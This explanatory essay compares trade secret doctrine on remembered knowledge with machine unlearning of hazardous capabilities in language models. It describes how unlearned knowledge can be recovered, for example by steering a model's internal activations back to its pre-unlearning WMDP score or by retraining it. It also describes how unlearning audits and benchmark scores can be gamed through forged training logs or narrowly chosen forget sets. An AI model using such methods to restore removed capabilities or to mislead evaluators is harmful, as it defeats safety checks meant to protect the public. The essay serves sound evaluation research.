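# Legal standards for forgotten knowledge and how they apply to unlearning in AI models

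## How courts and engineers ask whether knowledge is gone

Trade secret law and machine unlearning both deal with knowledge that someone wants out of use after a person or a machine has learned it. In the legal case, an engineer leaves a company for a competitor and still remembers the first company's confidential information. In the technical case, a developer finds that an AI model has a hazardous capability, meaning an ability that could materially help someone cause serious harm, for example with biological weapons. The developer then tries unlearning, which means changing the trained model so that it loses specified data, knowledge or abilities, without the expense of retraining it from scratch.

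An outsider, such as a judge or a safety evaluator, has to decide whether the person or model can still use the knowledge. An engineer's claim that she has forgotten is unreliable because people misjudge their own memories and sometimes lie about them. Evaluators also can infer little from a model's wrong answer to one question about how it will answer others.

### The secret and the duty

A trade secret is information that has value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, uses the same conditions. It says that facts an employee has merely memorised can qualify, but it treats her personal skills separately. Lawyers call these skills general skill and knowledge, meaning what a worker has learned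 in a trade and may use for any later employer. For example, a chemist who remembers the exact temperature at which her old firm cured a resin may be carrying a trade secret, but she may use her general sense of how resins behave in any later job.

The federal statute, published on the US government site govinfo, defines misappropriation as acquiring a secret by improper means, or disclosing or using it without consent. So an engineer who learned the secret properly in her job does nothing wrong by remembering it, but she may not disclose or use it without consent. According to the summary in PolicyRisk's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, improper means do not include reverse engineering or independent discovery, so a rival who works out the curing temperature independently may use it freely.

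### How a language model holds what it has learned

A language model is a program that predicts the next word, or piece of a word, from the text before it. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are numbers, usually billions of them. Training begins with weights that are close to random. The training program runs text through the model, computes a loss (how little probability the model gave to the words that actually came next), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

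$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss and η for the step size. Fine-tuning continues this process from the finished weights, using a smaller, chosen set of text. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, or to make a model decline certain requests.

This procedure does not produce a list of facts. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey by Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), describes knowledge in these models as spread over many weights, with each fact entangled with others, so that changing one can damage unrelated ones. A developer therefore cannot find a fact's entry and delete it. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, by Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), distinguishes training, which reduces error on a finite set of examples, from learning, which reduces error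 on the wider range of cases those examples came from. A model that has learned can handle questions that appear nowhere in its training text, and it may still handle them after a developer has cancelled the influence of any particular document.

Unlearning usually starts from two collections of text. The forget set is the material whose influence the developer wants to remove, and the retain set is the material on which performance must survive. The simplest method runs training backwards on the first and forwards on the second:

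$$\theta' = \theta - \eta_r \nabla L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) + \eta_f \nabla L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)$$

With the plus sign, each step makes the model worse at predicting the forget set. According to Shankar and colleagues, this procedure moves the weights along a new path rather than back along the one training took, and it leaves most of the model's internal representations of the material in place.

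### What courts ask instead

Courts can examine records of which files the engineer opened, when her new employer drafted its design, and what her new job involves. Her own account of what she remembers would be weak evidence, because she has a motive to say "nothing" and nobody can check. It would also be only partly relevant, since the duty is about use.

Courts have four substitutes for asking directly whether someone has forgotten something. The first is to show that there was no exposure. If the people who built a product worked in a clean room, using only a vetted specification and never seeing the protected original, they have nothing to forget. The second is to show that the design came from an independent source, in which case it doesn't matter what anyone remembers. Third, where exposure is certain, a court may consider how likely the person is to use the knowledge. The doctrine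 of inevitable disclosure allows some courts to restrict a new job that the worker could not do without the old employer's secrets. Finally, a court may limit a person's role without trying to determine what they remember. In a 1980 appeal, Circuit Judge Edwards described an order forbidding Exxon's lawyers to advise one part of a subsidiary during a proceeding that might force Exxon to give that part up.

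No court has adopted these doctrines as a test of whether a hazardous capability is gone from an AI model, so the comparison is still an argument that needs testing at each step. Part of it looks promising, since keeping dangerous material out of the training data is a fair counterpart to a clean room. But the comparison could fail in at least two places. First, an evaluator can copy a model, question a thousand copies, inspect the weights and retrain them. No judge can do any of that to an engineer, so it may be worth asking directly whether a model still has the knowledge, even though courts avoid that question with people. Second, restrictions may work less well for models than for people. An order limiting someone's role works because she can understand it and fears the penalty for breaking it, but anyone can download and retrain an open-weight model, including a stranger who has no such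 fear.

### What happens when people try to forget

Psychologists can test whether knowledge is gone more directly than judges can, because they control what their subjects learn. Bjork and Bjork argued in *Continuing Influences of To-Be-Forgotten Information* (1996) that information people try to forget becomes harder to retrieve but stays "at essentially full strength" on other measures, such as recognition and completing words from a few of their letters.

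The subjects watched a series of words with a signal halfway through. A row of minus signs meant that they should forget the earlier words, and a row of plus signs meant that they should remember them. In a third version, the first half contained pairs of shapes to compare instead of words. The subjects then recalled the words from the second half. Earlier words normally interfere with recall of later ones, so the amount of interference shows whether the earlier words are still active in memory. The test detected no interference after a forget signal. Recall was better than after a remember signal and statistically no different from recall in the version with no earlier words.

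In some other tests, the interference returned. The first experiment had 18 undergraduates and 16 words in each half of the list. Before some of the recall tests, the students took a recognition test in which they picked out words from the second half. Interference returned to the level that followed a remember signal when the wrong options included four of the 16 forgotten words, but not when they were all new words. A 1973 study by the Bjorks and a colleague had also found that interference returned after a recognition test, but not after a few minutes of arithmetic.

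The second experiment, with 48 undergraduates and 12 words in each half, used a test that made no reference to the lists. The students filled in the missing letters of words such as "dolphin" or "violin". They completed 74% of the fragments whose words they had been trying to forget and 81% of those they had been trying to remember, against roughly 25% for words they had not seen. The difference between 74% and 81% was not statistically significant. On the recall test that followed, the forgotten words still caused no measurable interference. From this contrast, Bjork and Bjork concluded that the forget signal blocks conscious access to the occasion of learning but leaves the words themselves active.

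"Full strength" is a strong phrase for this evidence. The claim rests partly on a failure to find a difference among 48 people, each of whom saw only three fragments of the relevant kind per condition, so a modest loss could easily have gone unnoticed. Neither experiment tested recall of the forgotten words themselves. Bjork and Bjork relied on earlier work for that, and for the findings that people recognise such words normally and relearn them as fast as any others.

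Larger and more recent experiments support the main pattern. Abel, Kuchler and colleagues (2021), in *List-method directed forgetting*, faked a computer crash and told some students to forget the list they had just studied because it was the wrong one. Among students who then learned a second list, those told to forget the first recalled 31.5% of it after 30 seconds, while those told to remember it recalled 44.5%. A similar gap remained after 20 minutes. Without a second list to learn, the instruction made no reliable difference. In a separate experiment with 312 students, recognition was the same whichever instruction they had received, even a day later. However, a recognition test shows people the studied words, so it may revive a memory they couldn't reach before.

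A later experiment by the Bjorks is closer to the engineer's situation. As Buchli (2026) describes in *The more “mental miles” traveled during daydreaming task, the greater one's susceptibility*, subjects studied a list of non-famous names and later judged which names in a mixed list were famous. People who had tried to remember the first list wrongly called 36% of its names famous, compared with 52% for people who had tried to forget it. The second group had lost track of where they had seen the names and mistook familiarity for fame. Buchli prefers a different explanation from the Bjorks', which is that an instruction to forget prompts people to think about something else, and this change of mental context cuts off the earlier list. On both accounts, the names stay familiar. If trade secrets behave in the same way, an engineer who has sincerely forgotten her old employer's design might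 reproduce it and believe it to be her own idea, in which case her honesty would not protect the old employer.

Experiments on memory suppression provide serious evidence that forgotten material can lose its influence. Wang, Luppi and colleagues (2019), in *Reconsidering unconscious persistence*, had 30 adults learn word pairs and then, on seeing the first word of certain pairs, repeatedly stop the second from coming to mind. In what they took to be a separate study, the subjects then solved puzzles such as finding the word that links "opera", "hand" and "dish" (it is "soap"). Having studied a solution earlier normally helps people find it, but this benefit disappeared for the words the subjects had blocked. A second experiment repeated the result, although blocked words were no longer at a disadvantage when subjects deliberately searched their memory of the pairs for solutions. Hu, Bergström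 and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing Unwanted Memories Reduces Their Unintended Influences*, had already reviewed similar findings. Niczyporuk (2025), in *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts*, judges that this kind of forgetting replicates well, though less robustly when the memory test uses a new cue.

The two bodies of work probably do not contradict each other, because their procedures differ. Wang's subjects repeatedly practised blocking particular words, while the Bjorks' subjects received a single signal for an entire list. The exit interview and contract reminder that a departing engineer gets are much closer to that single signal.

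### Suppression and erasure

These experiments depend on a distinction between suppression and erasure that matters just as much for models. Suppressed knowledge doesn't appear under some conditions but can be recovered under others. If knowledge has been erased, the person or model does no better on any test than one that never had it. For a model, the natural comparison is a never-exposed baseline, a comparable model trained without the forbidden material. The list that began with shapes was the Bjorks' baseline. Their results show how a single test can mislead, because the forgotten words matched the baseline on interference but were far from it on word fragments.

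Shankar and colleagues add a middle level, at which the model's internal representations of the material are weaker but still partly recoverable. They reserve "true forgetting" for equivalence to a model retrained without the forget set, and conclude that none of the families of methods they reviewed achieves it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) defines the ideal as weights that give practically no information about the forget set. This standard may be too strict. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that even a model retrained without the forget set can predict some of it correctly, because it learned the same patterns from other data. The choice of definition affects which models pass.

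Whether current unlearning methods only suppress knowledge is partly an open question. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) conjectures that they suppress the output while the knowledge remains in the model's hidden states, the intermediate results of its computation. Maharjan and Liu (2026), in *ShadowBench*, tested a similar idea with a direct and an indirect measure, much as the Bjorks had. They used three unlearning methods to try to make two small open-weight models forget Elon Musk. The direct questions named him, while the indirect ones described him without his name and required the model to pick another fact about him from several options. They kept only indirect questions that the original model had answered correctly, so the starting score on these was 100%.

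After unlearning, Qwen3-8B still answered between 58% and 69% of indirect questions about Musk correctly, and his name appeared in its written reasoning about nine times in ten. This is good evidence that the knowledge survived. It is weaker evidence that the model lost direct recall while keeping indirect recall, because with two of the three methods its answers to direct questions overlapped with the reference answers almost as much as before. Accuracy on similar indirect questions about people the model was supposed to remember also fell, to between 74% and 77%, so some of the apparent forgetting was general damage. This damage was clearer in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose indirect accuracy dropped to 40% or less on Musk and to between 36% and 52% on the people it was supposed to remember.

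Facts about a celebrity are easy to study and harmless. For hazardous knowledge, Shankar and colleagues describe an experiment that used a multiple-choice test of dangerous biology to score models that had undergone unlearning. Łucki and colleagues, who ran the experiment, adjusted the signals inside a model as it ran, without changing its weights, and brought its score back to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning.

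## Naming what must be forgotten

Łucki and colleagues could tell that knowledge of dangerous biology had come back because they used the same fixed list of questions before and after, and someone had already decided what belonged on that list. Courts similarly require anyone who sues over trade secrets to specify what the secrets are. In 2025, a $64 million verdict failed on appeal partly because the plaintiff had never properly done so.

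### How exactly a plaintiff must describe its secret

A company suing a former chemist has good reason to describe its secret broadly, for instance as "our process for curing resin". But any resin chemist knows most of what goes into such a process, so federal courts require the company to identify its secret with "sufficient particularity". *9th Circuit Ruling Offers Guidance on Timing of Trade Secrets Disclosures* (Demers, Nemec and colleagues, 2025) quotes the standard as enough detail "to separate it from matters of general knowledge in the trade". The company would have to give the curing temperature, and probably the type of resin. Otherwise a court cannot tell whether the chemist took something from the company or got better at her job while working there.

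California also sets a deadline for identifying the secret. Under section 2019.210 of its Code of Civil Procedure, a plaintiff who sues under the state's trade secret act must do so with "reasonable particularity" before starting discovery about the secret. Discovery is the stage at which each side can demand the other's documents, so without this rule a plaintiff could read the defendant's files first and tailor its description to what it found.

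Federal appeals courts disagree about whether federal claims also need an early deadline for identifying the secrets. Quintara Biosciences, a DNA-sequencing company, accused a former business partner of taking 11 secrets. The trial judge drew on California's rule and struck out nine as too vague. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit held that he had gone too far, because the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act doesn't set a time for identifying secrets. Whether a description is particular enough is a question of fact, which courts should normally settle at trial or at summary judgment (a ruling without a trial, when the evidence leaves no real dispute). The Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia and four nearby states, took a stricter view the same year. It upheld the dismissal of Sysco Machinery's complaint at the start of the case, according to Faegre Drinker's *Federal Appellate Courts Continue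 to Require That Trade Secrets Be Defined* (2026). Sysco had attached technical drawings that it had already deposited with the US Copyright Office, which undermined its claim that they were secret.

On 3 November 2026, the Second Circuit, which covers New York and two neighbouring states, revived SS&C Technologies' claims against a rival financial technology company and applied a broad definition of "use" (Brachmann, 2026, *Second Circuit Follows Third Circuit in Applying Broad 'Use' Definition*). Under a broad definition, more of what a competitor does could count as using the secret, so it becomes more important to define the secret precisely.

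A jury awarded $64 million to Coda Development, a Czech inventor's company, after finding that Goodyear had stolen its self-inflating tyre technology. The trial judge threw out the award, and the Federal Circuit upheld that decision in December 2025. Several of Coda's descriptions of its trade secrets listed what the product contained or did, without "detail regarding how those functions are carried out", as the court put it (quoted in Fenwick's *Trade Secrets Under Pressure*). The court could not distinguish them from design ideas already known in the field. Another alleged secret was a set of pump-pressure test results, and Coda's only evidence that Goodyear had used them was a 2009 email mentioning one of the values.

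Filing more documents does not solve the problem. In January 2026 the same court ruled against Applied Predictive Technologies, which had filed hundreds of exhibits, expert reports and technical documents without linking them to a defined secret. Faegre Drinker explains that judges do not have to search the record to assemble a plaintiff's definition.

### General skill, secrets and memory

Even when the information is described precisely, the court must still decide whether it is a secret or part of the worker's general skill and knowledge. According to FindLaw's *The Inevitable Disclosure Doctrine*, a guide for lawyers, courts first ask whether competitors already know the information or could easily find it out. They are less willing to protect what an employee could have learned from manuals or courses, had begun to develop before the firm hired her, or worked out largely on her own initiative.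 They also hesitate when a ban would keep her from finding comparable work, a concern that has more to do with her livelihood than with secrecy.

Some judges once refused to protect secrets that an employee carried only in memory, reasoning that no court could order a man "to wipe clean the slate of his memory". Nearly all courts have since abandoned this exception, and the Supreme Court of Washington explained why in *Ed Nowogroski Ins., Inc. v. Rucker* (1999).

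In 1993 three salesmen left a Seattle insurance agency for a rival and solicited their old clients. The agency's files recorded each client's name, coverage and expiry dates. Its staff manuals and employment agreements required employees to keep this information confidential. The trial judge ruled that the files were trade secrets but that information the men remembered was not. One of them, Darwin Rieck, testified that he knew his fifty largest clients well enough to need no notes. The judge set damages for Rieck and another of the salesmen, Jerry Kiser, at half the commissions on the clients each had solicited, but excluded Rieck's fifty largest. Rieck therefore owed $5,969.50, while Kiser owed $73,306 for essentially the same conduct.

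The Supreme Court of Washington agreed with an appeals court that Rieck should pay for the fifty as well. The state's statute protects "information", and its examples include methods and techniques, which need not be written down. The judges rejected an older "memory rule" that let departing agents use customer names they remembered. They quoted a treatise's criticism that distinguishing written from memorised information "places a premium upon good memory and a penalty upon forgetfulness". Other states had decided differently, including Georgia, which protected only tangible customer lists.

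Nobody ordered Rieck to forget his clients, and he remained free to compete with the agency and to use the general knowledge and experience he had gained there. The opinion quotes a California ruling that lets a former employee tell customers about a new job but not solicit their business, so a letter to the same fifty people could be lawful or unlawful depending on what it said.

The Ohio Supreme Court's *Al Minor & Assoc., Inc. v. Martin* (2008) reached the same result on simpler facts. Robert Martin, a pension analyst, had signed no employment contract and took no documents when he resigned. Working from memory, he persuaded 15 of his old firm's roughly 500 clients to switch to him. The court rejected his argument that the firm should have no right to control the use of his memory. The award against him was $25,973 for fees the firm would have earned.

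Rieck and Martin both knew where their information came from. York University's *Is Knowledge Now Infringing On Trade Secret?*, a commentary on the Ohio case, raises the harder question of whether someone could break the law by using a secret subconsciously. The Bjorks' experiment with non-famous names suggests that an honest person could do this.

### Contracts that let people use what they remember

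Companies can agree to a different rule. Some confidentiality agreements contain a residuals clause, which lets the company receiving the information use whatever its staff retain in their "unaided memory". Suppose a large software firm meets dozens of start-ups a year, and its engineers read a confidential design from one of them. If the firm later builds a similar product, it could face a lawsuit over what those engineers remembered. A residuals clause reduces that risk by letting them use the ideas they remember, though they may not go back to the documents. Careful drafters exclude anything a person memorised on purpose and state that the clause grants no licence to patents or copyrights. The start-up still takes a considerable risk, because an engineer may remember the most important idea in its design.

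This bargain depends on people having poor memories. An engineer who reads a hundred-page specification will remember its general approach and perhaps a few numbers. Language models can retain much more. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) notes that they memorise part of their training data exactly or almost exactly. A model working without search tools or documents in its prompt draws only on its weights, so all its knowledge is in a sense "unaided memory". If a court applied such a clause to a model trained on the confidential documents, the exception could remove all the protection the agreement provides. A company that shares secrets under a residuals clause would be wise to expressly exclude model training.

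### Documents, facts and abilities

A developer who wants a model to "forget dangerous biology" could be targeting particular documents, such as one paper on designing viruses; a fact, wherever the model learned it; or an ability, such as guiding a novice through a dangerous procedure.

Documents are the easiest to specify. Bogen and colleagues point out that a developer can search a training dataset like a database and delete the documents found before training begins. A trained model's weights can't be searched this way, so the thorough way to remove a document is to train a new model without it. Researchers often call this the "gold standard" of unlearning. Bogen and colleagues keep the quotation marks because this method targets only the documents, and the new model may be able to infer their contents from the remaining training data.

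A model that has never seen a particular phone number may still produce it, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. A model trained without one person's records may still infer her health status if a user supplies her address and age, because it has learned from the records of similar people. CommonCanvas, an image generator, was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, but these included people's own photographs of Mickey Mouse, from which the model learned to draw something that a court might judge substantially similar to the copyrighted character.

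A developer who wants to remove a fact has to find every document that states it and then consider which others imply it. Removing an ability is even harder. Bogen and colleagues argue that formulas for toxic molecules can be derived from an ordinary high school chemistry curriculum, and that removing all of high school chemistry to prevent this would probably go too far. This is a good argument against promising that a model can never produce such a formula, but a weaker one against removing anything, because, as they acknowledge, a formula is not enough to make a molecule. A developer could keep the curriculum and remove specialised material that would help with the later steps. Some people would still be able to make the molecule, but perhaps fewer.

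Many developers settle for suppressing outputs instead. They may train the model further so that it avoids a subject, or put a filter between the model and its users. Bogen and colleagues observe that most of what researchers call unlearning in generative AI is suppression, and that it has more in common with alignment, the training that shapes how a model behaves. Suppression can cover what a model has inferred as well as what was in its training data, which removing documents cannot do reliably. But it serves a different goal from removal, so if a law requires a company to take someone's records out of its training data, hiding them from users probably does not comply. A filter may even require the system to keep the knowledge, since software that blocks pictures of Spiderman has to recognise him.

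For hazardous capabilities, suppression might be good enough when the model runs only on its developer's servers, because only the help that users can actually get matters there. Bogen and colleagues suspect that most interested parties really care about outputs. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the filter, so its developer needs a target that concerns the weights.

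A user can also put removed knowledge back by including it in a prompt. A model that has forgotten a paper may still explain it well once someone pastes it in. A developer therefore has to say whether the target is what the model knows unaided or what it can help a person do with the relevant documents. A model that meets the first target could still fall far short of the second. Bogen and colleagues imagine a user who already has a recipe for a toxic molecule and only needs help with the parts he doesn't understand.

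The Federal Circuit rejected Coda's descriptions because they gave an outcome and left out the knowledge behind it, and it would have rejected "the ability to help make a biological weapon" for the same reason. Courts insist on specific knowledge so that everyone else can go on using the rest. A safety evaluator cannot simply adopt that rule, because checking only for specific knowledge may miss a model that reaches the same outcome by another route. It seems better to describe the ability for testing and list the knowledge separately for removal. The list would also need a reason for each item, because a forget set of ten thousand unexplained papers would resemble Applied Predictive Technologies' exhibits.

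Trade secret law has a category that suits abilities better, the compilation. Washington's statute protects compilations, and a collection can be secret even when many of its parts are public. Much of the danger from a model may likewise lie in selecting and connecting pieces that a novice could find but would not know how to combine. Applied Predictive Technologies called some of its secrets compilations and lost because it did not explain clearly enough how their value came from not being generally known. An evaluator could take on the same burden by stating who the model would help and what that person could not have put together alone. A version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework quoted by Bogen and colleagues took roughly this approach. One threshold was whether a model gave "meaningfully improved assistance" that would let someone with basic training in a relevant field create a chemical,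 biological, radiological or nuclear threat.

### What a low score on WMDP means

Researchers often avoid these difficulties by using WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, as their definition of hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). Specialists worked out how someone might use biology, chemistry or computer hacking to cause harm. They then wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to the dangerous steps or is closely related to them, leaving out anything too sensitive to publish. The benchmark has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions, of which 1,273 concern biology, 408 chemistry and 1,987 cybersecurity.

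The most dangerous material is deliberately left out of the test, so the test relies on an inference. If a model cannot answer questions about the surrounding subject, it probably cannot supply the dangerous details either. This inference is reasonable for a model that has never studied the subject, but less reliable after unlearning. A developer who chose the forget set to match the questions could lower the score while leaving the more dangerous knowledge largely untouched.

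Guessing also affects the score. Suppose that a model knows the answers to a fraction *k* of the questions and guesses the rest at random. Its expected score *s* is then

$$s = k + \frac{1-k}{4}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{4s-1}{3}$$

The model that Łucki and colleagues attacked scored 64.4% on the biology questions before unlearning, so by this formula it knew roughly 53% of the answers. The formula is crude, since a model can often rule out one or two options without knowing the right one. A model that guessed on all 1,273 questions would usually score between about 22.6% and 27.4%. A score of 31% would therefore be a sign that a model still had some useful knowledge, even if only enough to eliminate some wrong answers. A score of 15% would be more suspicious, because a model can hardly score so far below chance unless something in it distinguishes the right answers from the wrong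 ones.

Even a score of exactly 25% shows only that the model does no better than guessing in this format. A low score is consistent with either suppression or erasure, as the attack by Łucki and colleagues showed. It may also reflect general damage to the model, which is why researchers test other subjects too. Bogen and colleagues object that multiple-choice questions leave out the open-ended case in which a user supplies some of the missing information and asks the model to reason from it.

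A score of 25%, the level of chance, may not be the right goal. A model never exposed to the dangerous material might score higher, because someone with a sound general education in biology can answer some questions about dangerous biology. Pushing the score down to chance could then remove the model's equivalent of general skill and knowledge.

### Targets that are too wide or too narrow

Li and colleagues encountered this problem when they tested their unlearning method, RMU. On a separate exam covering many academic subjects, which they used to check for side effects, the model's accuracy stayed fairly steady in college biology but fell sharply in virology. Most questions about viruses come from people with legitimate reasons to ask, such as medical students and vaccine researchers, and a model that cannot answer them is less useful to people who defend against biological threats.

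An unlearning target can be too broad or too narrow. Bogen and colleagues suggest that a developer could stop an image generator from drawing Spiderman by removing everything about comic books, spiders, the human form and the colours red and blue. This might work, but it would leave the generator nearly useless. If the developer removed only the copyrighted pictures of Spiderman, the model could still learn the character from photographs of people in Halloween costumes. For hazardous knowledge, too narrow a target is probably more dangerous, because the developer can truthfully report that every listed document is gone while the model keeps the ability.

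If a judge defines a secret too widely, an engineer may lose her career, so courts have good reason to keep the definition narrow. Defining what a model must forget too widely makes the model less useful, which its users and developer may be able to tolerate, but defining it too narrowly could lead to a serious attack. This is a reason to use a wider definition for a model than a court would for an engineer, though not one so wide that doctors lose a useful source of help.

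However broadly the target is defined, the evaluator should have it in writing before unlearning begins, along with the neighbouring knowledge that the model must keep. Otherwise, the developer could see the results first and then choose a definition of the hazard under which the model passes. California's deadline is a sensible precedent for this requirement.

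## Choosing what "forgotten" will mean

A developer and an evaluator can agree in writing on what a model should forget and still disagree about whether it has forgotten it, because researchers define success in several ways. Some definitions concern the source of the model's knowledge and compare the model with one that never trained on certain documents. Others concern what the model can do, regardless of its training data.

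Researchers disagree about what "unlearning" should mean. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that the term should be used only for removing the influence of a precisely specified set of training data. Triantafillou and colleagues call that "untraining" and want to reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour. A developer who reports successful unlearning could mean either, so an evaluator needs to know which definition the developer used.

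### Matching a retrained model

The strictest definition is exact unlearning. Training involves chance, since the starting weights are random and so is the order in which the program reads the documents. Two runs on the same data give different weights, so a training procedure produces a distribution, meaning a range of possible models, some more likely than others. Exact unlearning requires two distributions to be the same:

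$$U(A(D), F, D) \overset{d}{=} A(D \setminus F)$$

Here D is the training data, F is the forget set, and A(D) is the model trained on D. U is the unlearning procedure, and D∖F is the training data without the forget set.

A developer can meet this definition by discarding the model and training a new one on D∖F. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, describe a method that takes less computation but must be set up before training. The developer splits the data into separate portions, trains a model on each and combines their answers. To delete a document, the developer then retrains only the model that was trained on it. But Bogen and colleagues point out that developers cannot apply this method to a model already trained in the ordinary way, and Yoon and colleagues say that exact unlearning is rarely attainable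 for large models.

A model that passes owes nothing to the forget set. It may still know a great deal about the subject.

Proving that a model has passed is difficult. A developer could log every training step, recording the batch of examples used and the weights before and after. An auditor could then rerun any step and check that the weights match the log, allowing for small numerical differences between computers. But Thudi and colleagues showed that, for a step that used the deleted example, a developer could find another batch, without that example, that changes the weights almost identically. Substituting that batch in the log would make it look as if the old model had been trained without the deleted example, even though the model hadn't changed. The researchers conclude that the finished weights cannot show whether a model has passed, and that a developer can only offer auditable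 evidence of having run a suitable procedure. Courts face a similar problem when a finished product may look the same whether or not its designers saw a secret. The outcome may then depend on which side bears the burden of proof.

Approximate unlearning relaxes the requirement. The two distributions may differ, but only within limits set by two numbers, ε (epsilon) and δ (delta). For every possible event E,

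$$\Pr[U \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[A \in E] + \delta \quad \text{and} \quad \Pr[A \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[U \in E] + \delta$$

where U now stands for the unlearned model and A for the retrained one. An event can be anything one might find out about a model, such as whether it can answer a certain question about a deleted document. Suppose that 2% of retrained models can answer it, that ε is 0.1 and that δ is 0.00001. Since e^0.1 is about 1.105, the chance that the unlearned model can answer is at most

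$$1.105 \times 0.02 + 0.00001 \approx 0.0221$$

or about 2.2%. The other inequality gives a minimum of about 1.8%. So whoever asks the question will learn very little about whether the developer retrained the model or used the shortcut.

The value of the guarantee depends heavily on ε. If ε were 5, the multiplier would be about 148, and the upper limit on the probability of the same event would be above 100%, so it would exclude nothing. δ matters most for rare events. Something that never happens in a retrained model may happen in the unlearned one with a probability of up to δ, here one in 100,000. If ε and δ are both zero, the definition is the same as exact unlearning.

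The inequalities come from differential privacy, a mathematical theory for limiting what a computation reveals about any one person's data. Recent work such as *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) still starts from them. Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, note that measuring the closeness of the two distributions directly is impractical for large models. Estimating the distributions would take many full training runs. Researchers instead use substitutes such as membership inference, which means trying to tell from a model's behaviour whether a particular document was in its training data. Failing to detect a document is useful evidence, but it doesn't establish any particular ε.

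### Protecting users who do not mean to copy

A novelist who uses a language model may worry that it will give her someone else's paragraph without her recognising it. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026) defines a kind of training that would protect her. Under US copyright law, a person copies a work only if she had access to it and produced something substantially similar. Independent creation is allowed, however close the result. Cohen therefore asks what the same user would have produced in a clean room, without access to the work.

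For each copyrighted work, Cohen considers a hypothetical model trained on the same data without that work or anything derived from it. The user works with this model in the same way as with the real one. She is "β-blameless" if her chance of producing something substantially similar to the missing work is at most β (beta), whichever work is missing. So β describes how careful she is. She may own a copy of the work and know it well, as long as she is able to avoid copying it. A training procedure is "(κ, β)-clean" if every β-blameless user has a chance of at most κ (kappa) of copying any copyrighted work when she uses the real model.

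Cohen proves that differentially private training is clean if no copyrighted work contributes to more than one item in the training data. Leaving out some small terms, the risk is

$$\kappa \approx e^{\varepsilon} N \beta$$

where N is the number of copyrighted works that the data draw on. With ε at 5 and N at 200,000, the risk is about 30 million times β. Someone writing a wedding toast might accept a 10% risk of copying. By this formula he would need a β of about three in a billion, although Cohen's own illustration gives one in a million, which the formula does not support. Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user could achieve a β somewhere between one in a million and one in a billion. At one in a billion, the toast carries a risk of about 3%. At one in a million, the bound is above 100% and promises nothing. Cohen accepts that the result is mostly of theoretical interest, and thinks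 it more practical for fine-tuning on tens of thousands of items than for training a large model from the beginning.

The definition is still valuable because it corrects a mistake. Vyas, Kakade and Barak had proposed comparing a model's answer to a single prompt with that of a model without access to the work. Cohen proved that a model could pass this test and still let a user reconstruct its entire training dataset, because each answer could reveal a little of the data and the user could keep asking. An evaluator testing a model for hazardous knowledge could make the same mistake by grading answers one at a time.

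Clean training gives no protection against people who set out to copy. Cohen regards this as unavoidable, since a determined user can always get a model to reproduce something, if only by pasting it in and asking for it back. No one, including the user, can check whether the user was blameless. These limits are tolerable in copyright, where a deliberate copier can take the blame, but much less so for biological weapons, where malicious users are the main reason for removing the knowledge.

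### Comparing what models can do

A capability standard is concerned with that malicious user. A model passes if it does no better than a never-exposed baseline on a test of the hazardous capability, even after someone has made a stated effort to restore what it lost. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, use a definition of this type. Their forget set is a collection of examples that demonstrate the unwanted ability, and these need not have appeared in the training data. They retrain the model on such examples in several ways and count the highest score that any attempt produces. One way to write the standard is

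$$\max_{r \in R} T(r(M)) \le \max_{r \in R} T(r(M_0)) + m$$

M is the model under test and M₀ is the baseline. T is the test score, R is the agreed list of efforts to restore the ability (including no effort), and m is a small margin for measurement error.

An experiment by Lee and colleagues shows why the standard has to include trying to restore the knowledge. They trained a small model on a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English and a billion of Korean, and a baseline on the English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to imitate the baseline's outputs until the two agreed almost perfectly on text in both languages. Judging by its outputs, the bilingual model's Korean was gone. But when they trained both models on Korean text, the formerly bilingual one learned it significantly faster. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to imitate the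 same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the baseline. The bilingual model's weights must therefore have kept something useful for learning Korean that did not show in its outputs.

A developer may be able to do better than match a baseline that never saw the material. *DETER* (2026) reports that suppressing a subject throughout training, rather than leaving the material out, made it substantially harder to teach the model that subject afterward. An evaluator might reasonably ask that an open-weight model be harder to reteach than the baseline.

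Training a second frontier model as the baseline would also usually cost far too much. Yoon and colleagues suggest substitutes, such as a pair of smaller models or a copy of the model saved before it saw the forget set, provided that the developer states what the substitute fails to capture. A small baseline is especially doubtful for hazardous capabilities, because a larger model might work out things that the small one could not.

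### The legal questions they resemble

Each of these standards has a rough counterpart among the questions that courts ask.

| Standard | What a pass shows | Closest legal question |
|---|---|---|
| Exact unlearning | The forget set has no remaining influence on the model | Did the people who built this product ever see the secret? |
| Approximate unlearning | Any remaining influence is within the limits set by ε and δ | Would the design have been much the same without the secret? |
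| Clean training | A user who would rarely copy in a clean room rarely copies in reality | Did this person copy the work or create her own? |
| Capability standard | The model does no better than the baseline, even after the listed efforts | Could this person do the new job without using the old employer's secrets? |

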